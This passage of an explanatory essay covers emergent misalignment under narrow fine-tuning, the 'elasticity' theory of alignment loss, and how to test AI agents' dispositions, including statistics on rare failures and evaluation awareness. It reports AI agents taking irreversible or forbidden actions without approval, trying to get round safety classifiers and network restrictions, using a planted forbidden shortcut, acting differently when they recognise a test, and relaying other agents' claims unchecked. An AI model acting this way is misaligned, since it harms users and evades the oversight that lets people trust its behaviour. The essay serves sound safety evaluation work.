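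Training on self-descriptions changed behaviour, which is surprising because models' self-descriptions and behaviour are usually only weakly related. The internal disturbance during training may matter as much as the statements, since the model has to keep its answer while the disturbance pushes it the other way. The method worked less consistently on Llama 3 8B, and the Qwen model began to lose general ability after 30 steps of training.

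### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. The table shows the change in each score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| General health questions | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Questions from health professionals | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Broad misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
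| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's Model Spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Beneficial training did little to stop later training from changing the targeted behaviour. The model given beneficial training became almost as bad at answering general health questions as the other model, but much less of the damage spread beyond health.

However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, whereas the baseline in the earlier experiments had received the same amount as the model being tested. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. They suggest that a few steps of supervised fine-tuning bring out a persona only shallowly, while reinforcement learning entrenches it. Their results fit this idea but don't establish it.

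### The theory of elasticity

An earlier theory implies that alignment should be easy to lose. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pre-training. They attribute this to developers using far more text in pre-training than in alignment training.

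They treat a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. A model of limited size can't compress every dataset perfectly, so fitting some new data makes it slightly worse at compressing the old. Ji and colleagues derive that the loss is greater for smaller datasets and compare this to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one:

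$$F \propto |D_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{model}} \,\|\, P_{D_i})$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$, and $\Delta D_{\text{KL}}$ is the increase in the distance between the model's predictions and that dataset. They act as the spring's stiffness and stretch. The force $F$ is the same for every dataset. If the pre-training data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, a small amount of new training should increase the model's distance from the alignment data about 10,000 times as much as its distance from the pre-training data.

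The derivation assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. The order could matter a great deal, because the most recent examples may have an influence much out of proportion to their number. Ji and colleagues also assume that the text follows a particular statistical distribution, and they call this assumption the theory's main weakness.

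Their first experiment tested whether models resist alignment. They saved three copies of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers and earlier copies on later copies' answers. The later copies had a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Their task might also have been easier because they had already had a chance to learn everything in the earlier copies' answers.

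The second experiment tested how quickly alignment disappears. Ji and colleagues trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The versions trained on more safe answers started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline then slowed, which they attribute to the model approaching its pre-trained behaviour. They found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. But the later examples directly taught the unwanted behaviour, so a decline alone doesn't show that the model was reverting to its pre-trained behaviour.

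*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the elasticity theory to individual training examples. The theory only partly explains emergent misalignment. It can explain why alignment weakens, but a model that had reverted to average pre-training text wouldn't recommend bank robbery to someone short of money. Narrow training seems to strengthen a particular character from that text.

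Rao and colleagues suggest that the pull may even reverse after alignment training. In their experiment, safe advice required smaller changes to the model's weights than risky advice did, as if the model now returned more easily to its aligned state. But the safe answers were also longer, which might explain the difference. In the experiments on beneficial traits, the same number of conversations had very different effects depending on what the researchers rewarded, so the volume of data alone can't explain those effects.

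### Why do some dispositions last longer?

Jagadeesh and colleagues report resistance tests only for the model trained on several fields, so their results do not show whether broad training caused the durability they observed. Breadth is an obvious explanation, because a disposition that a model has practised in 12 fields might survive the loss of one. However, training on health alone also improved behaviour in unrelated areas, so breadth may not be necessary. Applying the same harmful fine-tuning to both the health-only model and the broadly trained one would test whether breadth makes a disposition last.

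What the later data covers seems to matter at least as much as its amount. Just 120 good examples nearly eliminated misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 10,000 did not reliably remove them when prompts resembled insecure code. The content of the good examples also matters when they are mixed with bad ones. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers from one field, and misalignment appeared on ordinary questions when between 25% and 75% of the answers were wrong. Dubiński and colleagues used conversations as the good examples, and GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions even when 90% of the data was bad. The conversations resemble the test questions, so the model could learn to behave well there and badly in code.

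The evidence about model size is harder to reconcile. In experiments by Ji and colleagues, larger Qwen models lost their trained behaviour faster at first. If that trend continued beyond the largest model they tested, which had only 7 billion parameters, the largest commercial models would lose their trained behaviour most easily. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, also became misaligned after narrow training. The model trained on beneficial traits kept most of its broader alignment, but Jagadeesh and colleagues don't give its size or compare it with smaller models that had the same training.

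## How can a disposition be tested before anyone relies on it?

A company that lets an agent manage its files needs to know whether the agent will ask before deleting something nobody can restore. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, lists training runs in which the model took forbidden or possibly irreversible actions without checking with the user first. In a milder case, a user asked only how a feature worked. The model noticed a bug, considered asking before fixing it, and then changed the code without asking, but it told the user about the change and offered to undo it.

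### A test plan for one disposition

It helps to write the disposition as an "if … then" profile: if the agent is about to do something it can't undo and the user hasn't clearly approved, then it asks and waits for an answer. By this definition the bug fix is not a failure, because the user could reverse it. The tester also needs matching tasks in which the action is easy to undo. Without them, an agent that asks before every step would get a perfect score, even though its users would probably start approving requests without reading them.

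The log of tool calls is the best evidence because it shows whether the agent sent the delete command before the user replied. The agent's statements about its principles are much weaker evidence, since Kang and colleagues' agents always endorsed the rules but sometimes broke them.

| Change | Example | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | The same prompt and files, 20 times | Chance affects whether the agent asks |
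| Reword the prompt | "Free up some disk space", "Make some room on this disk" | The agent reacts to particular phrases |
| Change the story | Patient records, film footage, a shop's invoices | The habit belongs to one kind of work |
| Change the harness | A command line, or a file manager with its own delete tool | The habit depends on the tools |
| Lengthen the run | The deletion comes after 5 steps, or after 200 | The habit weakens during long work |
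| Change the other agents | A second agent claims that the user has already agreed | The agent trusts other agents too readily |
| Update the model | All of the above on the new version | The disposition didn't carry over |

Three wordings, four stories, three harnesses, two lengths and two groups of other agents make 144 combinations. Running each one 20 times would take 2,880 runs, and the matching reversible tasks would double that. Running each combination twice would take only 288 runs, with 96 for each wording and 72 for each story, which is enough to notice a large effect. Those runs would also cover combinations that a tester would miss by changing one thing at a time.

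Retesting after an update is worthwhile even if the new version is better overall. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Opus 5 was less reckless still, but it ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8. An operator who moves an agent's persona and memory files to a different model should repeat the tests too.

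### Predictable averages and unpredictable actions

Suppose a tester scores several models in many situations, and the scores in any two situations correlate at 0.3. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average over ten situations then has a reliability of 0.81. If the correlation is only 0.1, the reliability is 0.53, below the 0.7 that Zhao and colleagues cite as the conventional minimum. Reaching 0.7 would then take 21 situations.

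Predicting what a model will do in one new situation is much harder. If $r$ is the correlation between single situations and $r_k$ the reliability of an average over $k$ of them, the average correlates with the next situation at

$$\rho = \sqrt{r_k\, r}$$

For $r = 0.3$ and ten situations this is 0.49, so the average explains about 24% of the variation between models in the next situation. Even an average over an unlimited number of situations would explain only 30%. Further testing makes the average more precise but soon does little to improve the prediction of a single action. A tester may establish that an agent asks before 80% of irreversible actions and still not know whether it will ask before the next deletion.

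Mehta estimated from repeated runs that testing each model only once misranks models 29.3% of the time. He also tried accepting an answer only if three runs agreed. This raised the accuracy of three of his four models from between 74% and 82% to about 88%, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, hardly improved. A developer could similarly have an agent plan a deletion three times and call in a person if the plans differ, but this wouldn't help with an agent that never asks before deleting.

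### Rare failures

Some failures are serious enough to matter even if they almost never happen. If an agent fails with probability $p$ on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1% on the true failure rate. The true rate may be much lower, but at 1%, 10,000 deployed runs would produce about 100 failures.

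The runs also have to be independent. If a tester runs each of 30 scenarios ten times and the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 300 runs contain only 30 independent observations, and the upper limit is about 10%.

In Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Opus 5, the model tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, a test of 300 runs has a 97% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 30,000 runs. For failures this rare, monitoring real use is often the only practical test.

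A reported rate of 0% means little without the number of runs. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in one test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Zero failures in 30 runs would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 10%, and zero in 3,000 with a rate of about 0.1%. OpenAI has since added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

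### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the rate measured in testing will be wrong for deployment, and more runs won't fix it. The test can make an agent look more or less cautious than it would be in real use. An agent might ask permission because it suspects someone is checking, or delete files without asking because it has noticed they are fake.

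Suppose a model recognises a share $q_{\text{test}}$ of tests, mistakes a share $q_{\text{use}}$ of real tasks for tests, and asks permission $d$ percentage points more often when it believes it is in a test. If nothing else differs, then

$$\text{rate in tests} - \text{rate in use} = (q_{\text{test}} - q_{\text{use}})\,d$$

If the shares are 80% and 10% and $d$ is 25 points, the test overstates the rate of asking by 17.5 points. If $d$ is 1 point, the error is less than a point even for a model that recognises every test. A tester therefore has to know how much the behaviour changes as well as how often the model recognises a test.

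There is good evidence that models can recognise tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models about 746 records, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, with questions such as whether an interaction arose from a genuine need. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

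*EvalDetectBench* measures an ability, and its questions draw attention to the possibility of a test, so this result doesn't show that models look for signs of one without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by examining the activations of six open models. A simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale. But the classifier may have detected differences in wording that the models never used to decide whether they were in a test.

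Behavioural evidence suggests that $d$ is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues of whether models comply more with requests when they believe their answers are being observed. The difference was above 1% in only five of 25 models. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that a model's stated suspicion that it was being tested had limited effect on what it did.

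Anthropic tried to measure directly how suspecting a test affects Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour, by suppressing the internal representations associated with being tested. It reported "modest increases" in some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and limited effects on other tests. The model might therefore be somewhat less safe in use than in testing. Alternatively, suspecting a test may help the model recognise misuse, in which case it would do so in real use too. The blogger thezvi, who quotes Anthropic's findings in the post *Claude Opus 4.6*, thinks it shouldn't be difficult to find out which explanation is right.

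How often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of its awareness of tests. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models. Opus 5 mentioned it less than Sonnet 5, which Anthropic can't explain, but an analysis of its activations still found unspoken awareness of graders. In one case, Opus 5 used a command-line tool to open a web page against its instructions. Its activations suggested that it was considering how a grader would see this, even though it wasn't in training. If models often suspect a grader during ordinary work, $q_{\text{use}}$ is higher and tests are less misleading.

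The problem is most serious when a model behaves perfectly but often suspects that it is being tested. OpenAI gave the models Astra and Sol very hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut to the answer in the surrounding software. Sol tried to use it most of the time and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the setting was contrived and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in about half the runs. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests of Astra but concluded that they were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, according to the news site Transformer. Better training and recognition of the test would both produce low rates, so the results don't show that Astra was pretending.

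Testers can reduce the difference by using real tasks. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Real material can still contain clues. Li and colleagues had models rewrite the ends of real conversations and found that traces of the original model's style remained detectable after the last nine messages had been replaced.

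### What developers test before release

Anthropic's broadest test of character is an automated audit. One model probes the tested model in simulated scenarios, and another judges the results on several dozen dimensions. Each tested model goes through about 3,200 sessions based on about 1,600 scenarios, most of them written by hand. Opus 5 adhered to Anthropic's constitution better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and its character drifted significantly less over long interactions. Opus 5 was also slightly more condescending, as pilot users had noticed.

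This covers several rows of the test plan, since it varies the story and the prompt, includes long interactions and compares versions. But it runs an average of only two sessions per scenario, so it measures average behaviour across situations better than it shows how consistently a model acts in any one of them. Only some of the scenarios are likely to involve an irreversible action.

OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. These tests are useful for comparing versions, but OpenAI warns that their error rates don't represent ordinary use. A company that wants to estimate how often an agent will fail at the company's work needs to test it on a sample of those tasks.

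The judges may also miss the same problems as the tested model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another LessWrong post, points out that most of the evaluators in that card came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic again used its own models for Opus 5, with Opus 4.8 summarising about 1.5 million training episodes and Mythos 5 reviewing a draft of the alignment section.

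However, Mythos 5 found a significant gap in the draft, which hadn't discussed how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Internal reports had suggested that it could pass on their claims without checking them. An agent with this habit might delete a company's files because another agent had wrongly reported that they were backed up. Anthropic accepted the criticism and plans to include settings where the model directs other agents in future assessments.

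### Testing the model and the system

Anthropic mostly tested Opus 5 itself, in a variety of harnesses, rather than the apps people use it in. Testing a model separately makes it easier to find the cause of a change. If the tasks and harness stay the same and the new version asks less often, the change comes from the model. Testing this way also shows what would happen if a safeguard failed, which is why OpenAI runs many of its safety tests without the protections it uses in its products.

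Akkil and colleagues argue for testing the whole system, because only such a test can detect problems that arise from how its parts work together. For example, an agent might ask permission in a window that nobody reads, or two agents might each assume that the other has asked. Anthropic found a less obvious problem when it tested Opus 5 with safety classifiers that hand some requests to Opus 4.8. The combination was slightly less aligned on some dimensions than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 has lower alignment scores. Anthropic still considers the combination safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable.

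A whole-system test can also hide a change in the model. Suppose an agent asks before 80% of irreversible deletions, and separate software blocks 95% of the deletions the agent attempts without asking. Then 1% of deletions go through without approval. If an update reduces the rate of asking to 60%, that figure rises to 2%. A tester would need about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in unapproved deletions, but only about 80 runs of each to detect the fall in asking.
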